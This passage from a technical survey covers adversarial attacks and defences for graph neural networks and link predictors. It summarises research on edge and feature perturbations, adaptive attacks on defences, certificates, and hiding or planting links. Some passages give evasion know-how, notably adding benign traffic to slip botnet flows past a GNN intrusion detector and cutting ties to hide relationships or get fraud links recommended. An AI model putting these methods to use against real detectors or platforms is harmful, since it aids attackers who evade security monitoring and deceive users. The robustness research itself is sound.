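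This version of the attack depends on edges being allowed fractional weights. The budget limits the sum of the squared weights, so an attacker can add many weak connections while using little of it. Cora at 5% has 135 injected nodes and a $\Delta$ of about 25. If the attacker spread this evenly over all 2,708 papers, each connection would have a weight of only about 0.04, but every paper would have 135 of them. Their total weight would be about 5.6, which is more than that of the average paper's real connections. A system that accepts only whole edges would block this. Kohli and Sikdar recommend input filtering, and name better whole-edge versions of the attack as future work. Some applications expect weighted edges, such as traffic forecasting, where the weights represent distances between sensors.

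The damage also depends on how a model combines the features of a node's neighbours. On Cora at 5%, GraphSAGE, which takes their mean, lost 3.1 points, while GIN, which adds them up, lost 50.3. When Kohli and Sikdar swapped the two rules, GIN lost 4.7 points and GraphSAGE lost 49.3, so most of the resistance came from the mean. That protection depended on the injected nodes having zeros as features, which made them nearly harmless in themselves. When the features were random positive numbers instead, GraphSAGE with its usual mean lost 54.5 points.

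## Do attacks on node classification survive larger graphs and stronger defences?

Almost all the results in the last section come from undefended models on graphs of 1,000 to 20,000 nodes. Online services run graph neural networks on far larger graphs, and their operators can filter out suspicious edges or train the model to resist them.

Memory limits kept the early experiments small. The relaxed attack of Xu and colleagues stores a value for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The arXiv citation graph has 60 times as many papers as Cora-ML, and therefore 3,600 times as many pairs. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimated that such an attack on the arXiv graph would need about a terabyte of memory. Most of their experiments ran on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes. Dai and colleagues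 had already worked with 2.4 million nodes, but they let the attacker delete only one edge near each target.

### Searching one random block at a time

The solution of Geisler and colleagues is PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), an attack that also appears in the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues. As in the relaxed attack, each pair of nodes has a flip probability between 0 and 1, but the attacker works on only a small share of the pairs at any time:

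1. Draw a random block of pairs, with flip probabilities close to zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step that raises the model's error, and bring the total back within the budget.
3. Keep the pairs whose probabilities have risen and replace the others with newly drawn pairs.
4. After many rounds, stop drawing new pairs, fine-tune the probabilities and use them to draw whole edges.

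Memory use now depends on block size. For Products, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, the block contained 10 million pairs, so 500 rounds could cover less than 0.2% of the graph's 3 trillion pairs. The attack still worked, which suggests that harmful edges are common enough for a random sample to contain many.

Geisler and colleagues also changed what the attacker maximises. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps growing as a wrong answer becomes more confident, so an attacker who maximises it wastes many flips on nodes that the model already gets wrong. The floored margin of Xu and colleagues avoids this, but it rewards the attacker as much for weakening a very safe node as for tipping a doubtful one. The replacement is

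$$\ell_v=\tanh\Big(\max_{c\ne y_v}z_{v,c}-z_{v,y_v}\Big)$$

where $z_{v,c}$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ at node $v$. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, so the flips go to nodes that are close to changing class. On common test graphs, a better loss could double the damage from the same budget.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of a graph convolutional network that was already trained when the attacker changed 5% or 10% of the edges. The last column shows the results for DICE, the random baseline from the previous section.

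| Graph | Nodes | No attack | PR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 10% | DICE, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 82.7 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 80.9 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 62.0 | 75.1 |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 23.5 | 67.1 |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 46.5 | 68.8 |

Accuracy fell most on the two largest graphs, but it fell more on arXiv than on Products, which is 14 times the size. The graphs also differ in their features and in how many neighbours a node has, so four are too few to show that size itself makes a model fragile, though the results do show that size gives no protection. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a classifier that ignores the graph. However, that is about 1.2 million edges, far more than any plausible attacker could change unnoticed.

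Attacks on single targets are more realistic. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, PR-BCD changed the predicted class of 38% of targets in Cora-ML and 95% in Products. Part of this gap comes from the budget, because an average product has about 50 neighbours, which allows 12 changes, while most papers in Cora-ML allow only one or two. Geisler and colleagues also ran the single-target attack on a graph of 111 million papers. They attacked PPRGo, a model that scales well because it combines only the most relevant nodes for each prediction, in one step. With the same relative budget, the attack changed the predicted class of 92.5% of targets.

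These are evasion attacks by someone who knows the whole model. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the same block method to poisoning.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Geisler and colleagues also built a defence, the Soft Median. It replaces the usual sum or mean of the neighbours' features with a weighted mean that gives little weight to neighbours whose features are far from the median, such as the injected node with a score of −12 in the last section.

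They tested it on Cora-ML with two attacks, each changing 10% of the edges. When they planned the attack on an undefended network and applied the same changes to the defended one, the defended model was 75.2% accurate, 10.7 percentage points better than the undefended model. When they used an adaptive attack, planned against the defended model itself, accuracy fell to 69.0% and the advantage to 5.5 points.

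Adaptive attacks on whole graphs needed too much computing power for the larger datasets, so the Soft Median's good results there (69.5% accuracy on Products after 10% changes) come from attacks planned on an undefended model. The single-target attacks were adaptive at every graph size. On the graph of 111 million papers, the Soft Median reduced their success rate from 92.5% to 32.5%.

Most developers of defences had not run adaptive tests. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, picked seven prominent ones to attack. Three of these clean up the graph. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, and ProGNN learns a cleaner graph during training. GRAND trains on randomly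 altered features. GNNGuard, RGCN and the Soft Median give less weight to information that looks unreliable.

SVD-GCN was the hardest hit. Nettack wastes its budget on edges that the defence filters out, and gradients computed through the filter are too unstable to use. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore planned their attack with a simple approximation of the filter $L$:

$$L(A+\delta A)\approx L(A)+\delta A\circ W(A)$$

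Here $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $W(A)$ multiplies each one by a weight that is high if the change fits the graph's strong patterns and will probably pass the filter. They then tested the chosen edges on the real SVD-GCN. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell below 24% after they changed 2% of the edges. An earlier adaptive attack by SVD-GCN's developers did much less damage. The new attack took about three days to work out, and the one on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

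The full experiment used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with budgets of up to 15% of all edges for global attacks and up to twice the target's degree for targeted ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned the defences for robustness. For global attacks, they measured how much more accurate each model was than a classifier that ignores the edges, and summed this difference over budgets up to the point where the two accuracies were equal. For targeted attacks, they summed the share of correctly classified targets over the budgets.

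Adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks planned on an undefended network. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network, and most of the others did about as well as one. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their developers had reported.

The defences had different weaknesses. Adding edges to high-degree nodes worked especially well against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences, but a defence can pass it and still be weak. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the test had not included the graphs made to attack it.

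Testing a defence only against fixed attacks measures how well it works against attackers who do not know about it. Such attackers exist, and few real attackers know every parameter of a model. But this protection may disappear once an attacker studies the defence, so it is weak evidence of robustness. Even tests with attacks adapted to the defence give only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack may exist.

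### When the correct answer changes

All these tests count a changed prediction as an error. Gosch and colleagues object that the correct answer may have changed too, and they measured how often this happens in synthetic graphs.

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes, giving each node one of two classes at random. Each node's features came from one of two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and the distance between the curves determined how much the features revealed about the class. Two nodes of the same class had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge, and two nodes of different classes a 0.15% chance, which gives a node about as many neighbours of each kind as in Cora. They then added a new node, connected it to extra nodes of the other class, and calculated its most likely class from everything visible in the graph. The rule that always picks this class is called the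 Bayes classifier, and no other classifier is more accurate on average.

The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed. The columns differ in how accurate the best classifier would be if it used the features alone.

| Edges added | Features 68% accurate | Features 93% accurate | Features 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
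| The node's degree | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The degree plus two | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

A short calculation explains the last row. An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, so each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 4.2, and neighbours from opposite classes cancel out. Nettack's budget is the node's degree plus two. Once the attacker has used it, neighbours from the wrong class outnumber those from the right class by at least two. The edges alone then favour the wrong class by about 18 to 1, and only strong features can outweigh that.

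How much this matters depends on what determines a node's class. Adding false citations to a paper doesn't change its topic, and a fraudster who connects to honest users is still committing fraud. A model misled by these edges does make a mistake, but even the best possible classifier would make the same one if it assumed the edges were genuine, so the mistake is little evidence of a weakness specific to graph neural networks.

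The objection also applies to defences. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if its prediction stays the same after a node's most likely class has changed. They tested a graph convolutional network on graphs with weak features, with an attack budget equal to the target node's degree. When the new neighbours had features similar to the target's, 30% of the network's measured robustness was over-robustness. When the changes were generated by Nettack, the share was 11%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known classes along the edges, reduced the 30% to 21%.

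No one can calculate a node's most likely class in a real graph, but there are signs of the same pattern. In Cora-ML, the typical paper with only one neighbour kept its predicted class even after gaining more than ten edges to papers on another topic. This result is compatible with Nettack's success because these edges were not chosen to do the most harm.

Gosch and colleagues still found many changes that fooled the networks without altering the most likely class, so adversarial examples are real. Under strong attacks, their ranking of models was the same whether or not they corrected for changed classes, but under weak attacks it could differ. When the attack is strong, comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

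### Training on attacked graphs

In adversarial training, the defender attacks their own model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_i\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

Solving this exactly is too hard, so each round builds a new attacked graph $\tilde G$ against the current model and then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to fit it.

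Xu and colleagues reported gains from this method in 2019. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* attributes most of those gains to self-training, another step in their procedure, in which a first model guesses the classes of unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those guesses. The unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, so the second model had already learned classes for them on the clean graph. A more flexible model trained this way on Cora became almost perfectly robust by memorising those classes and ignoring the edges.

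The new experiments therefore removed the test nodes from the training graph. They also used GPRGNN, a network that learns how much to rely on nodes at each distance:

$$Z=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\hat A^kH\Big)$$

$H$ contains scores computed from each node's own features, and $\hat A^k$ mixes in the scores of nodes up to $k$ steps away. The mixing is fixed in a graph convolutional network, but here training sets the weights $\gamma_k$, so the model can rely less on the distances that the attacker exploits.

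The attack also had a new limit on top of the overall budget, which was that no node could gain or lose more than half as many edges as it started with. This addresses the objection about changed classes, because an attacker can no longer replace a whole neighbourhood. It also makes the attack milder, since a node with one edge can't gain or lose any.

The table shows accuracy (%) before and after an attack on the test nodes with a budget of 25% of their edges.

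| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, attacked | GPRGNN with adversarial training, no attack | GPRGNN with adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 45.3 | 50.8 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 15.8 | 28.4 | 37.8 | 33.8 |

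Adversarial training helped on every graph, including Squirrel, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes. It reduced accuracy on clean graphs little or not at all, except perhaps on Squirrel. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that each used the gradients of the model under test. The results are therefore stronger evidence of robustness than those for most earlier defences, although each model was tested against the same kind of attack it had trained against. The evolutionary search of Akhondzadeh and colleagues has since outperformed gradient attacks, so the models are probably less robust than these tests suggest.

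The choice of permitted changes affects what the model learns. On a small example graph, a GPRGNN trained without the limit on changes per node learned to ignore the edges almost completely. This made it very robust but left little reason to use a graph neural network.

### Certificates by majority vote

A certificate avoids the need to guess the attacker's best move. Randomised smoothing is the main way to get one for a large class of models, because it treats the model as a black box. For one node, it works as follows:

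1. Make thousands of random copies of the graph. In each, delete every existing edge with probability $p_-$ and add every missing edge with probability $p_+$.
2. Classify the node in every copy and take the most common answer as the prediction.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower limit $p_A$ on the winning class's true share, and an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's.
4. Work out the worst effect that a given number of added and deleted edges could have on these shares. If the winner stays ahead, the prediction is certified for that number.

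The last step is simple when $p_+=0$. Suppose that $p_-=0.8$, the winner has at least 70% of the votes and the runner-up has at most 20%. If an attacker adds one edge, the random deletions remove it in 80% of the copies, which then look exactly like copies of the clean graph. In the worst case, the other 20% all vote for the runner-up. The winner then has at least $0.8\times0.7=56\%$ and the runner-up at most $0.8\times0.2+0.2=36\%$, so no single added edge can change the prediction. With two added edges, only 64% of the copies are unaffected and the limits become 45% and 49%, so the certificate does not cover two additions. A similar calculation shows that the same votes would certify three deletions.

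Certifying a model against more added edges requires adding edges at random, so that an attacker's edges are hard to distinguish from the noise. A sparse graph has so many missing edges that the false ones can far outnumber the real ones. In Cora-ML, $p_+=0.1$ adds about 395,000 false edges to a graph with 7,981 real ones. Even much less noise can make a model far less accurate. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* reports that with $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on Citeseer fell from 72% to 38%, and only 1.7% of nodes were both correct and certified against three additions. Under the same noise, GPRGNN with adversarial training had 72% accuracy, and 69% of nodes were both correct and certified.

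In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to repair the noisy copies instead. Before each vote, they remove edges between nodes with dissimilar features and add edges between very similar ones, in numbers that match the expected noise. After the vote, they discard low-confidence answers. They proved that the certificate still holds after this filtering, as long as the filter uses only the random copy.

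On Citeseer, with certificates for up to 20 added edges, ordinary smoothing was only 14.7% accurate, worse than random guessing among six classes. Repairing the copies raised accuracy to 70.9%. When the confidence filter was also used, 72.6% of nodes were both correctly classified and certified. Running time rose by less than 1%.

These numbers should be compared with those of a classifier that ignores edges. No edge change can affect such a classifier, so all its correct answers are certified automatically. Lai and colleagues repair the graph using only the features, so much of the recovered accuracy may come from the features too. The certificate is valid either way, but the graph adds only the accuracy above that baseline.

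Smoothing also needs thousands of predictions per node, which made Geisler and colleagues doubt in 2021 that it could work on very large graphs. A newer method without random noise splits the edges into fixed groups, makes a smaller graph from each group and counts the model's prediction on each graph as one vote. A changed edge affects only one vote, so the prediction is safe if the attacker changes fewer edges than half the winning class's lead in votes. When Lai and colleagues added their repair step to a method of this type, the running time on a graph of more than 2 million nodes grew by less than 6%.

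### Attacks outside the edge budget

A certificate for edges does not protect against an attacker who changes features or, as in GRAPHTEXTACK, writes the text of new nodes. Researchers have mostly neglected features when designing defences. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, only one came with any discussion of feature changes.

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, show how simple a feature attack can be. They take a network without nonlinear functions and look for the feature changes $\Delta X$ that move its output $\hat A^LXW$ as far as possible, where $L$ is the number of layers and the squares of the changes may add up to at most $\gamma$. The best solution is

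$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt\gamma\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\lVert\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\rVert}\;w_1^\top$$

The fraction depends only on the graph and sets the size of each node's change, which is proportional to $\sqrt{d+1}$ for a node with $d$ neighbours. A node with 24 neighbours gets a change two and a half times as large as a node with three. The vector $w_1$ depends only on the model's weights and sets the direction of the change, which is the same for every node. The square roots appear because this pattern passes through the network's mixing step without shrinking, while every other pattern either shrinks or stays the same size.

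An attack that needs no gradients beat Nettack and another established method in all 20 targeted comparisons on Cora and Citeseer, and ran up to about 70 times as fast as Nettack. On graphs with continuous features, its changes were 97% to 104% as effective against four other types of network, so hiding the type of model would give little protection.

Mafi and colleagues also derived a form of adversarial training from the formula, and on both graphs it recovered a substantial part of the accuracy lost to their attack. The attack that inspired a defence is a weak test of it, for the reasons Mujkanovic and colleagues gave.

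Real attackers may have far fewer options than these budgets allow. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi et al., 2025) studies an attacker who has taken over a computer inside an organisation and wants to hide malicious traffic. Nodes are the endpoints of connections, edges are recorded flows of traffic, and the model labels each edge as benign or malicious. The attacker cannot edit the graph directly, see the model's predictions or erase past traffic. They can only add traffic, by sending harmless or malicious traffic to random computers or by bringing in new devices.

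Adding harmless traffic reduced detection the most. The model had detected every test flow from the Menti botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but under this attack its average detection rate was 2.7%. Adding malicious traffic sometimes made detection easier, because large amounts of it form a recognisable pattern. Adding new devices had an effect only with more than 100 of them. The objection about changed labels does not apply here, since a botnet's traffic is malicious whatever else the hijacked computer sends.

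Galli and colleagues hardened the model by copying benign flows, moving them to endpoints with very few connections and adding them to the training data. Average detection of Menti under attack rose to 92.6%, and performance on normal traffic stayed about the same. Gains were smaller for some other threats, and no hardened model detected everything.

Galli and colleagues took the three attacks from earlier work and did not redesign them against the hardened model. An attacker who cannot see the model's predictions would struggle to redesign them by trial and error, but could guess that the training used quiet endpoints and send the harmless traffic to busy servers instead.

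## How can a link be hidden from a link predictor, or a false one suggested?

The operator of a link predictor treats the highest-scoring pairs of unlinked nodes as likely relationships. Two friends who never declared their friendship may want a low score, while a fraudster who hopes a platform will recommend them to a stranger wants a high one. In both cases the attacker changes other edges, because editing the link itself would defeat the purpose or attract attention.

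### Scores that count shared neighbours

The simplest predictors assume that two people with many friends in common are probably friends themselves. Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms*, list nine scores of this kind. Three of them, called common neighbours, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation, depend only on the shared neighbours:

$$\text{CN}(u,v)=|N(u)\cap N(v)|,\qquad \text{AA}(u,v)=\sum_{w\in N(u)\cap N(v)}\frac{1}{\log d(w)},\qquad \text{RA}(u,v)=\sum_{w\in N(u)\cap N(v)}\frac{1}{d(w)}$$

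$N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, and $d(w)$ is the degree of a shared neighbour $w$. The last two scores give more weight to shared neighbours with low degree. Suppose two people share three neighbours, with degrees 2, 3 and 10, and one of the two people removes their link to one of these neighbours.

| | Common neighbours | Adamic-Adar | Resource allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 2.79 | 0.933 |
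| After dropping the neighbour of degree 2 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.433 |
| After dropping the neighbour of degree 10 | 2 | 2.35 | 0.833 |

Removing the neighbour of degree 2, who knows only these two people, more than halves the resource allocation score, while removing the popular one barely changes it. The common neighbours score falls by one either way. All nine scores are zero for a pair with no shared neighbours, so deleting one edge per shared neighbour hides a link from them completely.

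An attacker can suggest a false link by creating shared neighbours. If a fraudster befriends someone who already has $d$ friends, including the intended victim, the resource allocation score between fraudster and victim rises by $1/(d+1)$. The increase is 0.5 if the victim is this person's only friend, but 0.1 if the person has nine friends. The fraudster therefore gains most by befriending the victim's least connected friends.

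The other six scores also depend on the degrees of $u$ and $v$. The Sørensen score, for example, is $2\,\text{CN}(u,v)/(d(u)+d(v))$. If each person has six friends and they share three, the score is 0.5. If one of them drops a shared friend, the score falls to 0.36, but if that person instead drops a friend they don't share, it rises to 0.55. Removing the wrong friend can therefore make a hidden relationship easier to find.

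### Which versions of the problem are hard

Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks*, studied an attacker who can delete up to $k$ observed edges and wants to minimise the total score of a set of hidden links. They proved that finding the best deletions is NP-hard for all nine scores, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

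The problem becomes hard when many links must be hidden at once. Suppose every pair that wants to hide its link has the same one shared friend. A pair's link is hidden once either member drops this friend. Finding the fewest people who must do so to hide every link is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Hiding a single link is easy by comparison. For the three scores above, the best attack is to cut ties to the shared neighbours in order of degree, lowest first. For the other six, the attacker also cuts ties to shared neighbours, but at most one tie per neighbour, because cutting the second would not further reduce the number of shared neighbours. The attacker can work out how many ties to cut at each end of the link with a short calculation. Zhou and colleagues also found an efficient optimal method for hiding all the links within a group, such as a gang, from the first three scores.

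Scores that use the whole graph are harder to attack. The Katz score adds up all the walks between two nodes and gives less weight to longer ones:

$$\text{Katz}(u,v)=\sum_{l=1}^{\infty}\beta^l\,(A^l)_{uv}$$

The entry $(A^l)_{uv}$ is the number of walks of length $l$ between $u$ and $v$, and $\beta$ is a small positive number. Minimising this score is NP-hard even for one link. In a connected graph the score is lowest when all the nodes form a single chain with $u$ and $v$ at its ends, so an algorithm that found the best deletions could also decide whether a graph contains a route that visits every node exactly once, which is a classic hard problem.

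A greedy attack, which repeatedly deletes the edge that lowers the score most, still achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction. This guarantee holds because each deletion breaks some walks, and a broken walk can't be broken again, so later deletions bring diminishing returns. There is no such guarantee for average commute time, a score based on how long a random walker takes to get from $u$ to $v$ and back, because deleting an edge can raise or lower that score.

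Zhou and colleagues experimented on artificial networks and a Facebook network of 786 people with 12,291 friendships. When they had 20 links to hide, relatively few deletions greatly reduced those links' scores. For the local scores they tested, their bounds show that the best possible deletions would have lowered the score further by at most about 20% of its original value. Random deletions near the hidden links did little, so it matters which links are deleted, even when finding the best ones is impractical.

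### People who hide their own ties

The operator looks at rankings, so a pair whose score has been lowered may stay near the top if the scores of other pairs fall as well. Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, the published version of their earlier paper, therefore tried to lower the pair's position in the ranking. They proved that this makes finding the best changes NP-complete for the same nine scores, even when there is only one relationship to hide.

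Waniek and colleagues also proposed two methods that people can use without knowing the whole network. Suppose Ana has three undeclared friends. In closed triad removal, she repeatedly unfriends whoever is friends with the most of these three. Each cut removes a shared neighbour from one or more hidden pairs, and Waniek and colleagues proved that it can't raise the score of those pairs under any of the nine formulas. If Ana has just one undeclared friend, all their mutual friends tie, and the lowest-degree rule of Zhou and colleagues can break the tie.

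In open triad creation, Ana makes new friends who don't know her undeclared friends. She then shares neighbours with many other people, and her pairings with them may rank above the hidden pairs. For scores that divide by degree, Ana's extra friends also directly lower the hidden pairs' scores.

The largest test used records of 829,725 phone connections between 248,763 customers of a European telecom company. Each randomly chosen customer had three ties to hide and could make five changes. Adding ties had a negligible effect, although it helped in smaller networks. Removing ties worked much better, and alternating between the two brought no extra benefit. Hiding ties was generally harder in large, sparse networks, which suggests it would be hard for users of social media platforms.

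Waniek and colleagues also compared their methods with random changes to the same kinds of edges. In many cases the random changes left the hidden ties more exposed than before. But choosing changes well requires information a person may not have, such as the friend list of the person at the other end of the hidden tie. An operator who kept old copies of the network could also undo the changes, and then the only remedy is never to make the revealing connection.

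### Gradients through a graph autoencoder

Learned predictors have no fixed formula to work backwards from. A graph autoencoder uses a two-layer graph convolutional network to compute a vector $z_u$ for each node, and then turns the match between two vectors into a probability:

$$p_{uv}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u^\top z_v}}$$

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, designed the iterative gradient attack for this model. For a real link the loss is proportional to $-\log p_{uv}$, and for a false one it is $-\log(1-p_{uv})$, so the same attack serves both goals. The attacker trains the autoencoder on the clean graph and then repeats three steps:

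1. Compute the gradient of the target pair's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, and average the two entries for each pair of nodes.
2. Find the largest gradient that points to a possible change, which means a positive one for a missing edge or a negative one for an existing edge.
3. Make that change and start again from the altered graph.

The tests used a co-authorship network of scientists, a network of yeast proteins and a Facebook network of 4,039 people. The budget was the target's link degree, the number of other edges at its two ends. The table shows the percentage of targets for which the attack succeeded. The attacker always planned the changes on the autoencoder and, except in the second row, could change edges anywhere in the graph.

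| Predictor under attack | Co-authors | Yeast | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph autoencoder | 56.2 | 69.5 | 52.8 |
| Graph autoencoder, changes at one end of the link only | 23.7 | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| DeepWalk | 76.8 | 96.2 | 100 |
| node2vec, another random-walk embedding | 71.4 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Common neighbours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Resource allocation | 95.7 | 98.6 | 100 |

Oddly, the attack worked worst on the one model whose gradients it used. One possible reason is that the autoencoder learns separate weights for each node from the clean graph. These weights may retain some information about the original edges, while the common neighbours score uses only the altered graph. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) studies attacks on the training data, where the model does not keep its old weights.

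The budget explains much of the success against the simpler scores. Every shared neighbour adds two to the link degree, so the attacker always has at least twice as many changes as it takes to reduce the common neighbours score to zero. A version of DICE, which deletes random edges at the target's ends and adds others, fooled that score for 83% to 99% of targets without using gradients. Against the autoencoder, DICE succeeded for at most 2% of targets, so gradients mattered there. Recomputing them after every change also mattered, since choosing all the changes from a single gradient succeeded for only 15% to 37% of targets.

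With smaller budgets, the results depended strongly on the link degree. Three changes were enough for 68% of co-author links with a degree of 2 or 3, but for only 10% of those with a degree above 30. In the yeast network, three changes never worked on links with a degree above 12.

Limiting the attacker to one end of the link more than halved the success rate against the autoencoder. *GraphAttacker* (2021) similarly found that unrestricted changes usually worked better than changes at the ends of the target link, unlike in node classification. Chen and colleagues say their method, like many early attacks, needs too much memory for large graphs.

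### A predictor that uses only the local subgraph

SEAL is a link predictor that does not use separate weights for each node. For each pair of nodes, it extracts the small subgraph around them, labels every node in it by its position relative to the pair, and uses a graph neural network to classify the subgraph as "link" or "no link". This works because nearby edges carry most of the relevant information. A small subgraph is provably enough to approximate even the Katz score, with an error that shrinks at least exponentially as the subgraph's radius grows.

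In *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Ji and Li (2020) attacked SEAL without using gradients. Flipping one edge changes both the subgraph and the position labels of its nodes, but the usual gradient methods assume that these two inputs to the model vary independently. They instead tried each permitted flip near the pair, extracted the subgraph again and kept the flip that moved the prediction furthest towards the wrong answer. Flips also had to pass Nettack's test on the degree distribution.

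A version that was up to about ten times as fast tries only edge flips that affect shared neighbours, including those shared at a distance of two steps if the subgraph extends that far. It deletes edges among shared neighbours to hide a link, and adds edges that create more shared neighbours to suggest one.

The table shows the percentage of targets for which SEAL gave the wrong answer. Half the targets were real links to hide and half were false links to suggest, and each percentage combines the two. The budget was again roughly the link degree. SEAL was trained on the clean graph and was not retrained.

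| Graph | Full search | Faster search | Full search, attacker controls 25% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air routes | 96.3 | 98 | 66.3 |
| Co-authors | 100 | 79 | 97.5 |
| Worm neurons | 87.5 | 82 | 72.5 |
| Political blogs | 82.5 | 78 | 69.9 |

In one case from the co-author network, a single added edge made SEAL predict a link that did not exist. Well-connected targets were again harder to attack. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the nodes in the air network, attacks succeeded on 91% of links with a degree below 30 and 44% of those with a degree of 90 or more.

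The altered graphs also misled predictors that the attacker had not considered. On the air network, the AUC of resource allocation fell from 0.947 to 0.246, so false links usually scored higher than real ones. Preferential attachment, which multiplies the degrees of the two nodes regardless of which neighbours they have, fell only from 0.843 to 0.827. It was similarly stable on two of the other three graphs. On clean graphs, however, it was usually less accurate than SEAL and most of the other scores.

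### Distorting the strength of a link

Sometimes the existence of a link is public but its strength is sensitive, such as how many messages two people exchange. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *IGA-LWP*, adapted the iterative gradient attack to models that predict these weights. The attacker adds and removes no links, but changes the weights of existing ones to increase the squared error on a target:

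$$\mathcal L_t=(w_{uv}-w'_{uv})^2$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the true weight and $w'_{uv}$ is the prediction. In each round, the attacker changes the weight with the largest gradient by a fixed amount, up or down depending on the gradient's sign. The attacker plans these changes using a graph autoencoder with an attention mechanism, which learns how much each neighbour should count.

Pu and colleagues used four networks: neurons in a worm, the worm's metabolism, co-authors, and messages between students at the University of California, Irvine. They rescaled every weight $w$ to $e^{-1/w}$, which lies between 0 and 1, so one message becomes 0.37 and ten become 0.90. They attacked ten links in each of ten runs. For each link, the number of weights the attacker could change was half the sum of the degrees of the link's two ends. The global attack could change weights anywhere in the graph, while the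 local attack could change only those next to the target link.

The table shows the root mean squared error on the rescaled weights, and the correlation between predicted and true weights.

| Graph | Error before | Error, global attack | Error, local attack | Correlation before | Correlation, global attack | Correlation, local attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm neurons | 0.190 | 0.321 | 0.301 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
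| Worm metabolism | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.184 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Co-authors | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Student messages | 0.187 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.52 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

The global attack raised the error by 51% to 110%, while changing the same number of randomly chosen weights raised it by at most slightly more than 1%. On three graphs, the predictions no longer had any useful relationship to the true weights. The local attack, which is more realistic for an ordinary user, was nearly as strong, and slightly stronger on the co-author network. The formal budget limits how many weights change but not by how much, so it is hard to tell how noticeable the attack would be.

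Pu and colleagues also tested the locally altered graphs on predictors based on DeepWalk, node2vec and a graph convolutional network. The gradient attack caused larger errors than the two simpler attacks on every model and dataset, so an attacker would not need to know which of these predictors the operator uses.

### How one fact changes the score of another

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Link prediction here means finding missing facts. Many models learn a vector for each entity and relation, and compute the score

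$$\psi(s,r,o)=z_{s,r}^\top e_o$$

where $e_o$ is the vector of the object and $z_{s,r}$ combines those of the subject and the relation. In DistMult, a popular model, the combination simply multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, asked which single fact, if added or deleted, would most change a target fact's score after the model is retrained. In their example, the model predicts that Henriette is a parent of Violante of Bavaria, and deleting the fact that Ferdinand Maria is Violante's father changes this prediction.

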